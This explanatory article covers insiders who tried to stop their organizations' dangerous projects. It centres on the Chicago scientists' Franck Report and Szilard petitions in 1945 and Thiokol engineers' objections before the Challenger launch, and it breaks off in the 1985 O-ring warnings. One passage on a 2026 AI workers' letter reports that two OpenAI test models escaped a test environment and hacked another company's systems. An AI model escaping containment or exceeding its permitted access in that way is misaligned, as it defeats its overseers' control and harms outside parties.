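# Scientists and engineers who tried to stop or delay their own organizations' dangerous projects

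## What does it take for employees to stop a dangerous project?

Scientists, engineers and other employees have sometimes tried to stop, delay or change their own organization's projects because they thought them dangerous. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists on the atomic bomb project urged the US government not to use the weapon on Japan without warning. In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger in the cold. Later attempts concerned Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, Google's contracts with the US military, a version of Instagram for children and, most recently, the development of advanced AI. Most of these projects went ahead. Where one did not, it is hard to say how much the employees influenced the outcome.

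An insider is someone who works on a project, or for the organization that runs it, and knows things about it that outsiders do not. The term covers both an engineer who designed a dangerous part and a programmer three departments away who saw the contract mentioned on a mailing list, though the engineer can judge far more about the project. Managers, boards, generals or ministers usually decide whether a project continues. An insider who wants to stop it has to persuade them, deprive them of labor they need, bring in somebody with power over them, or hold a right that binds them.

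How hard it is to stop a dangerous project depends a good deal on how far the organization has committed itself through money, schedules, contracts and public promises. An engineer who doubts a bridge's design while it is still on paper is asking for a new drawing. Once the builder has ordered the steel and the mayor has announced an opening day, acting on the same doubt would mean breaking contracts and facing public embarrassment, even if the evidence about the bridge is the same.

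### Four routes

Voice means objecting from within, by memo, meeting, petition or vote. Exit means resigning or refusing to do the work. Both terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman. Roger Lowenstein (2025), a financial journalist, gives the example of a diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked. The complaint is clear, but the waitress may ignore it. Never coming back is more forceful but less clear, because the owner cannot tell whether the hamburger was the reason. An engineer's resignation is also unclear unless the engineer explains it.

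Disclosure means taking information to a regulator, a legislature or the press. Its most ordinary form is a complaint to a safety inspector. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, says in *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* that employees may file a complaint about a hazard at any time, but should not leave the worksite just because they have filed one.

Stop authority is a formal right, given by rule or contract, to halt work or withhold a required approval. A famous example is the andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota assembly line may pull on spotting a threat to the quality of the vehicle. Toyota UK's *Andon* describes the cord as a way to stop production, but the company told a reader who asked about this that a pull first alerts the team leader. The line then stops by default unless the team leader can deal with the problem within a set period. The worker can therefore force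 somebody to look at the problem quickly.

The ways employees can try to stop a dangerous project differ in who then decides whether it continues. If employees object internally or resign, the same managers still decide, though resignations leave them with fewer people to carry out their decision. Disclosing the danger brings in an outside body, which may have more power than the managers but usually knows less about the project. Only the authority to stop work lets employees make the decision themselves, and usually only for a short time.

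Some employees have a broad right to stop work. At Hanford, the Washington State site where the US government made plutonium for its first atomic bombs, contractors now clean up the waste. The Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* (2013) allows every employee there, regardless of employer, to stop work immediately and without fear of reprisal. The grounds include a danger to workers or the public, serious damage to a facility, and a release of radioactive or chemical material above the permitted limits. The responsible supervisor then resolves the issue. The federal rule behind the policy, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*, is narrower. It concerns hazards to which employees are exposed, and it requires workers to use the right in a "justifiable and responsible manner".

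Stop authority in ordinary industry lets workers halt a particular task at a particular time. Even the Hanford policy doesn't let a technician end the cleanup, just as the andon cord doesn't let anyone cancel a car model. The Chicago scientists and the Google employees objected to something larger than a task, and they had no comparable right to stop it.

### Who has to prove what

The same documents show why the burden of proof matters so much, meaning who must show that a project is safe before it goes ahead, or that it is unsafe before it stops. A Hanford employee who believes there is a danger may stop work, and is entitled to have the concern addressed before resuming. OSHA's protection for a worker who refuses a dangerous task is much harder to get. The worker must have asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and must genuinely believe it is imminent. A reasonable person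 would have to agree that there is a real risk of death or serious injury, and there must be no time for an inspection. A worker who meets every condition and still suffers retaliation (dismissal, demotion, exclusion or legal threats in response to the objection) has 30 days to complain.

The right to refuse work also covers only hazards to the worker personally, so it does not protect an aircraft engineer who refuses out of fear for the passengers.

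When nobody can show whether a project is safe or unsafe, the burden of proof can decide whether it stops. The project stops if its supporters must prove it safe, and continues if its opponents must prove it dangerous. In 1945 the burden fell on those who wanted an alternative to bombing a city. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the advice to the government from the Scientific Panel of four leading physicists, stated that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". By that reasoning, a demonstration had to be likely to end the war before it could replace the attack. The government's Interim Committee on the bomb agreed on June 21, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

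### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian state railway, which served its customers badly even though competition from trucks for freight should have pushed its managers to improve. Hirschman argued that the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, while the state made up the lost revenue, so the managers felt no pressure from either complaints or losses.

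Exit can weaken voice in this way wherever the people who care most leave first. In a laboratory, the employees most worried about safety may resign one after another, and each resignation leaves fewer people to raise objections. Those who remain are on average less worried, or less free to leave.

But exit can also strengthen voice, so long as it remains a threat. A manager has more reason to listen to someone who could plausibly leave and whose departure would hurt. Hirschman called the relationship between exit and voice a "seesaw". A complaint has no force if the employee is too unlikely to leave, but if leaving is too easy, nobody bothers to complain. The order also matters because, as Lowenstein points out, someone who has left can no longer use voice, while someone who has complained can complain again or leave.

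Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that delays exit. Loyal members stay longer than the state of the organization would justify, and they try to improve it in the meantime. Loyalty helps only in moderation, because an organization doesn't need to bargain with members who will obviously never leave. Organizations can deliberately produce such members by making it hard to join or leave.

Hirschman also discussed what he called public evils, which harm people whether or not they belong to the organization. This discussion applies more directly to dangerous projects than the general points above about customers and members. A physicist who leaves a weapons laboratory, unlike a diner who leaves a bad restaurant, still has to live with what it produces. Hirschman argued that because leaving brings no escape, a member may stay to prevent something worse, and that this reason seems stronger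 as the organization gets worse. He had in mind the US officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War and did not resign. The choice for such people is between objecting from within and resigning in protest to object from outside. This qualifies Lowenstein's point, because a former employee can still speak, though without attending meetings or getting new information.

The argument for staying is sometimes correct, but people can also use it to justify keeping their salary. An observer can rarely tell whether someone is staying because of the argument or the salary, and often that person cannot tell either.

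Scholars who tried to test Hirschman's scheme found it less simple than it looks, because each term covers several kinds of conduct. Exit includes both quitting quietly and quitting at a press conference. Voice ranges from a polite memo to a petition with thousands of names. The scheme is most useful for deciding what to look for in a case, such as how credible the threat to leave was and who had already left, but it does not predict which objection will succeed.

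### What counts as stopping

When people say that employees "stopped" a project, they can mean at least four things: the organization ended the project, delayed it, continued the work but changed how the result was used, or left the project unchanged and changed only the rules for later ones.

None of these is better in itself, because insiders ask for different things. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather, so a delay would have given them everything they asked for. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) asked for a change in how the bomb would be used, not for anyone to stop building it. It proposed that the United States first reveal the bomb in a demonstration over an uninhabited area, according to the Nuclear Museum.

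A change in an organization's rules can be less lasting than it looks, because the organization can withdraw a promise it made only to itself. After its employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

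Even when a project really ends in one place, the work may go ahead because another team, company or machine does it, which is called substitution. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. It kept its access to AI because OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted similar terms, as did Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Nolan.

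Managers often argue that if the company stops, a rival will do the work anyway, so stopping would lose money and protect nobody. That conclusion follows only if the rival is just as fast, capable and careful. The argument also doesn't apply to employees who only want to avoid taking part in the work themselves.

### Who gets the credit

Suppose employees protest against a project in the spring and the company cancels it in the autumn. Saying the protest caused the cancellation means that without the protest, the company would have continued the project or stopped it later. The order of events cannot prove this. The project may have been over budget, the customer may have lost interest, or a regulator may have been about to act. An event such as an accident can also lead to both the protest and the cancellation without either influencing the other.

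In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company's systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested in an interview that the industry might have to slow down. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, and both companies said they agreed with the letter's aim. It would therefore be hard to tell whether any slowdown that followed was due to the letter, the hack or the leaders' own wishes, especially as some of the signers would help make the decision.

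Records that decision-makers made before they knew the outcome are better evidence than their public explanations. A company may credit its staff to look responsive, or may cite business reasons to avoid encouraging another petition.

In 2018 Google's staff petitioned against Project Maven, several resigned, and the company did not renew the contract. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that in April 2026 hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked the chief executive to keep the company's systems out of classified defense work. Google went ahead. The cases are not a perfect match, since the 2018 petition had thousands of signatures and the later one had roughly a thousand. Still, the contrast is a reason to doubt that a petition was enough on its own in 2018, though it may well have been necessary.

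Even if a project survives, an objection may have changed its terms, or made managers more cautious about the next proposal, as Nolan reports happened at Google after Maven.

### The main cases

People remember best the warnings that proved right, so the well-known cases are not a fair sample of all objections.

| Year | Project | What insiders asked for | Route | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
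| 1945 | Atomic bomb | A demonstration before any attack on Japan | Voice | President Truman and his advisers | The US bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without a demonstration |
| 1986 | Challenger launch | A delay until warmer weather | Voice; one manager refused to sign the approval | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | The launch went ahead and seven astronauts died |
| 2018 | Boeing 737 MAX | A pause in production | Voice | Boeing's managers | Production continued; regulators grounded the plane in 2019 after two crashes |
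| 2018 | Google's work on Project Maven | An end to the work | Voice and exit | Google's management | Google let the contract lapse and adopted rules that it later loosened |
| 2021 | Instagram for children | Frances Haugen, a former employee, sought outside oversight of Facebook; other critics sought an end to the project | Disclosure | Facebook's management | Facebook paused the project |
| 2026 | Google's AI for classified military work | A refusal of such work | Voice | Google's management | Google signed the agreement |
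| 2026 | Development of the most capable AI models | Government support for ways to pace development | Voice, in a public letter | The US government and the AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the aim in July |

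## Why did the Chicago scientists fail to stop the use of the atomic bomb?

Opposition to bombing a Japanese city was strongest at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. The laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret program to build an atomic bomb, and its scientists had run the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. Vaynman (2005) notes in *Nuclear Time Capsule* that by June 1945 Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was racing to finish it, while work at Chicago had slowed. The Chicago scientists therefore had time to think about what would come next.

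Many of the Chicago scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and that reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Hardly anyone left the project as the German threat faded (the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the famous exception). The Chicago scientists wanted the government to use the bomb differently or to wait, and they did not ask it to end the work.

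### Szilard's meeting with Byrnes

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had helped start the project by drafting the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic power. By the spring of 1945 he was asking what the bomb was now for. Szilard recalled in taped reminiscences that secrecy left "no intermediate level in the government" where scientists could take such a question. The President was the only person they felt sure they were allowed to approach.

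In a memorandum for Roosevelt, Szilard warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union, suggested delaying the bomb's use and asked for a cabinet-level committee that scientists could address. Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for May 8. On April 12 he showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, expecting a scolding for going outside the usual channels. Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Within minutes, Compton's assistant came to Szilard's door and told him that Roosevelt had died.

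Szilard knew nobody close to Harry Truman, the new president, but he guessed that such a large project must employ somebody from Kansas City, Truman's political home. He was right, and that connection got him into the White House in late May. Truman's appointments secretary sent him to James Byrnes in South Carolina. Szilard did not know that Truman was about to make Byrnes secretary of state.

The meeting went badly. When Szilard said the Soviet Union might soon have a bomb of its own, Byrnes replied that, according to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, Russia had no uranium. Byrnes also asked how Congress could keep paying for atomic research if it saw no result for the two billion dollars already spent. He thought a display of American power might make the Soviets easier to deal with in Eastern Europe, while Szilard expected it to start an arms race that could destroy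 both countries. Both men believed the bomb would deeply impress Moscow, so more facts about the weapon would not have settled their disagreement.

Szilard later conceded part of Byrnes's argument. He decided that a government makes policy only under pressure, and that a bomb nobody knew about would not have created any.

The Army was furious about the visit to Byrnes. Groves told Walter Bartky, the Chicago associate director who had gone with Szilard, that giving Byrnes a secret document was a serious breach of security.

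### The decision of June 1

The Army was by then heavily committed to using the bomb. According to the Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, planners had chosen possible targets in Japan by the end of 1944, and a B-29 squadron trained specifically to deliver the weapon. Burr's (2005) collection of declassified documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, includes the report that Groves prepared for Truman's first full briefing in April. Groves wrote in it that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

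In May Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy. Its members included Byrnes as Truman's representative, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department and three senior science administrators. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised it: Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. The committee's official task covered wartime controls, publicity and postwar policy, but not whether to drop the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes Groves, who later explained that the committee was created "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show the public that the War Department had not decided alone. The bomb's use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" to Compton from the start.

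On June 1 the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson discussed the bomb with Truman on June 6.

Compton briefed the Chicago staff on June 2, and *The Manhattan Project* describes a flurry of activity afterwards. Compton had the physicist James Franck chair a committee on the bomb's social and political implications. Szilard believed that Compton did this partly to calm the uproar over the trip to see Byrnes. So the Chicago scientists began writing down their collective view only after the government's advisers had reached theirs.

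### The argument of the Franck Report

Franck's committee of seven, which included Szilard, finished on June 11. Its case for a demonstration rested on a chain of four claims.

The United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long. Franck and colleagues pointed out that scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and that Russian researchers could repeat the American work. They also thought Russia very likely had large reserves of uranium, since it covered a fifth of the world's land. Byrnes had accepted Groves's assumption that it did not. They expected other nations to need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

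An arms race would then leave the United States in danger even if it stayed ahead. An enemy who feared a larger American stockpile might be tempted to strike first, and American industry and population were crowded into a few large cities. Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could think of was to scatter those cities and industries across the country.

Because every country had reason to fear atomic war, the committee thought that only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement. Instead of relying on promises, the agreement would require inspectors to control uranium ore or account for every pound of it.

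A surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, because other nations would hardly believe that a country which had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon wanted to abolish it. The committee compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used, and which the American public did not want to use even to shorten the war.

The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, on "the desert or a barren island". If Japan fought on, the United States might still use it, provided the United Nations and the American public approved.

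The committee also considered what the United States should do if no agreement could be reached. In that case, it argued, even an early demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner. The United States should instead keep quiet and build up its lead, and the committee thought the country could have a substantial stockpile in five or six years. This part of the Franck Report is advice on how to stay ahead in nuclear weapons, though people often remember the report as a protest against them.

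The arms race the scientists predicted did come, but it might also have come after a demonstration. Stalin's government already distrusted Washington and had spies inside Los Alamos. The scientists could not show how much more mistrust a surprise attack would cause.

### The Scientific Panel's answer

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. According to the museum's history of the report, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives that a quicker end to the war would save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of the next one.

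On June 16, the Scientific Panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. This did not address the main reason Franck's committee had recommended a demonstration, which was to help prevent a later war. The Chicago scientists would have accepted some delay in ending the war with Japan.

There were reasonable arguments for the panel's position. The panel recognized an obligation to save American lives, and Franck's committee had said little about the soldiers and civilians who would die while diplomats arranged a demonstration. A failed demonstration would also have used up one of the two bombs expected by early August, though a third would have been ready later that month. The panel also reported that some scientists expected immediate use to improve international relations, and said its own view was closer to theirs. It gave almost no argument for this view, which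 contradicted the Franck committee's claim about trust.

The Scientific Panel's members then wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving political, social and military problems. Whether a demonstration would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender was surely a problem of that kind. Because the burden of proof fell on the proposal for a demonstration, the members' doubt that it would work was enough to defeat it.

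The panel did accept part of the argument about trust. It recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. On June 21 the Interim Committee adopted a weaker version, that Truman should mention the bomb to Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference, and otherwise reaffirmed its earlier advice. Stimson may never have read the Franck Report, but Burr's documents include a summary of its main arguments that Stimson's assistant George Harrison sent him on June 26, five days after the committee's decision.

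### Bard's dissent

Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, was the only member of the Interim Committee to dissent. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) proposed on June 27 giving Japan two or three days' warning. American envoys could meet Japanese representatives on the coast of China, tell them something about the bomb and offer whatever assurances Truman chose to make about the emperor. Bard suspected that Japan's government was looking for a way to surrender, but he admitted that nobody could judge the plan's chances without trying it.

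Bard's argument answered the Scientific Panel's reasoning, though he did not mention it. He thought the United States should try a warning because nobody knew whether one would work and little would be lost by giving it. His opponents would have disputed that the United States had so little to lose.

Bard left office on July 1. The historian Alice Kimball Smith wrote that he then put his case to Truman at the White House. Burr notes that Bard later denied the meeting, and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. Either way, Bard did not change the outcome, even though he had a vote on the committee and none of the scientists' trouble reaching officials.

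### The petitions of July 3 and July 17

By July Szilard no longer expected to change the decision, but he wanted a large number of scientists to go on record against using the bomb on moral grounds. In the letter he sent with his petition, *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he reminded colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against their government's crimes, even though Germans who protested had risked their lives and liberty. By protesting, the scientists would risk only the displeasure of the people in charge.

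*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), dated July 3, is the blunter of the two main versions. Szilard called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared the American bombing of Japan with the German raids on English cities that Americans had condemned a few years before. The signers asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war.

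Fifty-nine people at Chicago signed Szilard's petition, but hardly any of them were chemists. When Szilard asked the chemists why, they told him that the only thing that mattered was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it.

Szilard rewrote his petition to win more support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (July 17, 1945), he left out references to the annihilation of cities and the comparison with Germany. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Seventy people signed, at least fifteen of them chemists.

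Neither version of the petition called for a demonstration. On July 26 the Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam, and Japan did not accept them. A defender of the bombing could say that this met the petition's first condition, although the terms did not mention the atomic bomb or promise that the emperor could stay. An earlier draft of the terms had contained that promise, which Byrnes opposed.

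The physicist Eugene Wigner carried the petition to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. People there signed it readily until military authorities stopped it from circulating, saying that it revealed a usable bomb was near. Many other workers could not have signed because compartmentalization kept them from knowing they were building a bomb, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller meant to collect signatures. Oppenheimer, who in 1949 would himself advise against building the hydrogen bomb, talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

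Sources disagree about how many people signed Szilard's petition, partly because many typed copies circulated, some with signatures on separate sheets. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Howard Gest explains that he investigated because he had signed at Oak Ridge and a National Archives exhibition mentioned only 70 names. In the archive he found 67 signatures from Chicago on the July 17 version, at least 67 from Oak Ridge, and 18 on another petition dated July 13, about 152 in all. Other sources give 68 or 70 for Chicago and 88 for Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge signers had also endorsed a different text, which did ask for a demonstration.

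### What the Chicago poll showed

Compton wanted to know how widespread these views were, so he asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the laboratory under him, to poll the staff. Daniels had section chiefs show their staff five options, and the staff voted in secret. He dated the vote "Thursday, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday, and the vote probably took place on July 12. About two-thirds of the academic staff he polled took part. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

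| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to US forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a "renewed opportunity for surrender" before "full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Hold "an experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then offer a "new opportunity for surrender" before full use | 39 | 26% |
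| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but hold a "public experimental demonstration" to show what they can do | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the new weapons "as secret as possible" and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

Just 11 percent chose a demonstration and no military use. Options 2 and 3 also contain the word "demonstration", but both allowed full use if Japan refused to surrender. Together the three options drew 83 percent of the votes, which is presumably the origin of the common but mistaken claim that over 80 percent of the scientists wanted only a demonstration.

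A larger problem with the poll is that nobody defined a "military demonstration in Japan". It could mean an explosion over an empty bay, an attack on a naval base or the destruction of a city. According to the museum, the planners listed a demonstration before observers separately from one against a military target. The poll's wording came from a letter by Compton, who in June had used the phrase "military demonstration" while arguing against a harmless one, so he probably meant an attack. On the loosest reading, even the bombing of Hiroshima was a military demonstration, since Japan had three days to surrender before the bombing of Nagasaki.

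The scientists who picked this option may have understood it to mean something much milder than Compton probably meant. If so, a large majority opposed a surprise attack on a city. If they understood it as he probably meant it, only 39 percent voted against using the bomb on Japan as a first step.

Both sides used the poll's ambiguity. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan Project's district under Groves, combined the first two options and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Gizmodo quotes a writer who counted everyone willing to accept military use at some stage and got 87 percent. The poll's overall result depends on how one interprets the votes of the 46 percent who chose the second option, and no record shows what they thought they were voting for.

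### Who saw the petition

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House, but Franck and several others would sign only if it went through official channels. Szilard agreed, a decision he later regretted, and gave the petition to Compton on July 19.

Compton passed the papers to Nichols on July 24 and urged speed. Nichols sent them to Groves on July 25, with a letter that Gest found in the archives. Nichols recommended forwarding the papers to the President "with the proper comments", to keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels. He told Groves that, taken together, the papers generally supported the existing plans. That same day, the Army issued the order to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3.

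Groves kept the petition until August 1, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office. Truman was still at the Potsdam conference, about to sail for home. Gest writes in one place that Stimson was also in Europe and in another that he had returned on July 30. In any case, Harrison put the petition in the secret file.

R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, gave the reasons in a May 1946 memorandum: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country. But the panel had told the committee only in general terms that scientists disagreed, and had then sided against the Chicago group.

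Truman never saw the petition, and Gest found no sign that Stimson did. Among the papers, Gest found an envelope that Szilard had wanted opened only by the person authorized to open the President's mail. It had been torn open and had no receipt marks.

### Groves looks for evidence against Szilard

While Szilard's first petition was circulating, Groves was looking for grounds to act against him. On July 4, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in Washington in 1943 (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have accused him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had refused to answer one of Cherwell's questions because he was now working for the American government.

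After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret again. The likely reason, an intelligence officer told Szilard, was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project.

Less prominent signers may have suffered more for signing. The National Archives hold two lists, apparently from late 1945 and late 1946, that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with these details, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The museum reports that few signers continued in weapons work. Many could not get a security clearance, but others did not want to make weapons, so the lists alone do not show how many people the Army punished.

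### Could any scientist have changed the outcome?

Historians disagree about why the scientists failed partly because they disagree about how much Truman decided. In Burr's summary, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made "a real decision" between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption, inherited from Roosevelt's government, that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris takes a position between these two, arguing that Truman decided not to override existing plans.

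Bernstein wrote that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for the petition to stop it, and Gest, who had signed the petition, agreed. If Bernstein is right, the scientists were trying to influence a decision that nobody thought he was making.

Alperovitz's view seems to leave more room for persuasion, since someone weighing alternatives can change his mind. But Alperovitz also argues that Truman's government wanted the bomb as leverage against the Soviet Union. Sherwin noticed that Franck's committee also believed an attack would shock Moscow, so its warning would have encouraged an official who wanted that effect.

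Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided that it would not be enough after such a terrible war. This account suited him, but it suggests that delivering the petition would not have stopped the bombing.

People with better access than the scientists also failed to change the policy, including Bard, who sat on the committee. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, urged Truman in person and in writing to promise that Japan could keep its emperor, but the Potsdam terms did not include that promise. Stimson did save Kyoto, which military planners had ranked among the best targets, by insisting that they take it off the list. He had authority over the targets, and the planners could choose another city without changing the policy.

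A scientist might have had more influence in 1944, before the Army had targets and trained crews, but Germany was still fighting then and few scientists wanted to object. By June 1945, their best chance was probably to convince the Scientific Panel, whose four members the government had chosen to speak for them.

### The defeat of the May-Johnson bill

The same scientists had much more success a few months later, when they opposed the May-Johnson bill on the control of atomic energy. The War Department's allies in Congress introduced the bill in October 1945. It would have let military officers run the new agency and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it at first, so the Chicago scientists again disagreed with most of the panel.

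This time the scientists could argue in public. The House committee tried to finish its hearings in a day, but protests forced it to reopen them, and Szilard testified. Scientists from the project's sites formed associations, lobbied in Washington and explained the bomb to journalists and civic groups. Members of Franck's circle founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago*. Truman withdrew his support from the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

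*The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main drafter, asked the Army in January 1946 to declassify it as part of the campaign for McMahon's bill. The *Bulletin* printed it that May, after censors had removed several passages. One was a nontechnical sentence expressing the fear that a surprise attack might make other nations see America as "a nascent Germany".

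Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and a civilian commission took over from the Army. The scientists were only partly responsible, since McMahon and other senators wanted control of the subject for their own reasons, and Truman had his own doubts about the military bill. But the scientists had reached the decision-makers before the decision was made, and members of Congress who knew almost nothing about atomic energy needed their help to understand it.

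The scientists did not get everything they wanted. Congress gave the military a formal advisory role, and the international control that Franck's committee had argued for never came. Wellerstein explains in *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) that the act also created a broad new category of secret information, "restricted data", which the civilian commission would police.

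## Why was Challenger launched over its engineers' objections?

On the night of January 27, 1986, Morton Thiokol's engineers in Utah spent more than two hours on a conference call with the NASA managers responsible for the shuttle's booster rockets, arguing that the next morning would be too cold to launch Challenger. They had far better access to decision-makers than the Chicago scientists four decades earlier, whose petition never reached the President. Thiokol backed its engineers at first, but then four of its executives reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

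As far as NASA's booster manager knew, nobody recorded the call. The main evidence for it is testimony its participants gave within weeks to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

### The joint and its O-rings

Thiokol sent each booster to Florida by rail, in segments that workers joined near the launch pad. At each of these "field joints", a tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the next. A layer of putty and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, were supposed to keep the burning gas inside. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary ring.

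At ignition, the pressure inside the booster pushed its walls outward. The joint was stiffer than the walls on either side, so it bent, and the gap that the rings had to fill grew wider. In *Ethical Decisions*, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had worked on the joints since 1981, gives the increase as 0.042 inches. That was about as much as assembly had squeezed the rings, so a ring that did not spring back or shift quickly could lose contact with the metal.

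Thiokol's engineers divided the first six-tenths of a second after ignition into three periods. For the first 0.17 seconds, the secondary ring would probably seal if the primary ring failed. This became less likely between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds, and after that there would probably be no backup. A primary ring that sealed too slowly could therefore let gas through just as the secondary ring stopped being useful. Cold slowed the primary ring by stiffening the rubber and thickening the grease around it. Boisjoly compared the effect to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack.

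Some engineers had distrusted the joint since before the first shuttle flew. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, describes a pressure test in 1977. Thiokol, which Marshall supervised, expected pressure to squeeze the joint tighter, but the joint opened and both rings leaked. In January 1978, two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, called for a redesign to prevent leaks of hot gas and "catastrophic failure". Thiokol replied that the rings had leaked only after repeated cycles of pressure. Marshall's managers kept the design, mainly because full-size motors kept firing on the ground without leaking. In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the secondary ring as a dependable backup, which meant that the failure of one ring could destroy a shuttle, but the agency continued the flights.

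### The warnings of 1985

Before Challenger's last launch, the coldest had been in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit. When Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters, he saw that hot gas had leaked past the primary ring in two joints (engineers call this blow-by). The gas had blackened the grease between the rings, in one joint along a 110-degree arc.

In July 1985, after gas on an earlier flight had damaged a secondary O-ring in one of the booster's nozzle joints, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, the officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

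On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, asking for a team to work only on the joint. Otherwise, he warned, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (quoted in Michigan Public, *40 years after Challenger*, 2026). Thiokol set up a task force, but its members struggled to get attention and resources from a company busy shipping boosters. In October one of them, Robert Ebeling, began a status report with "HELP!"

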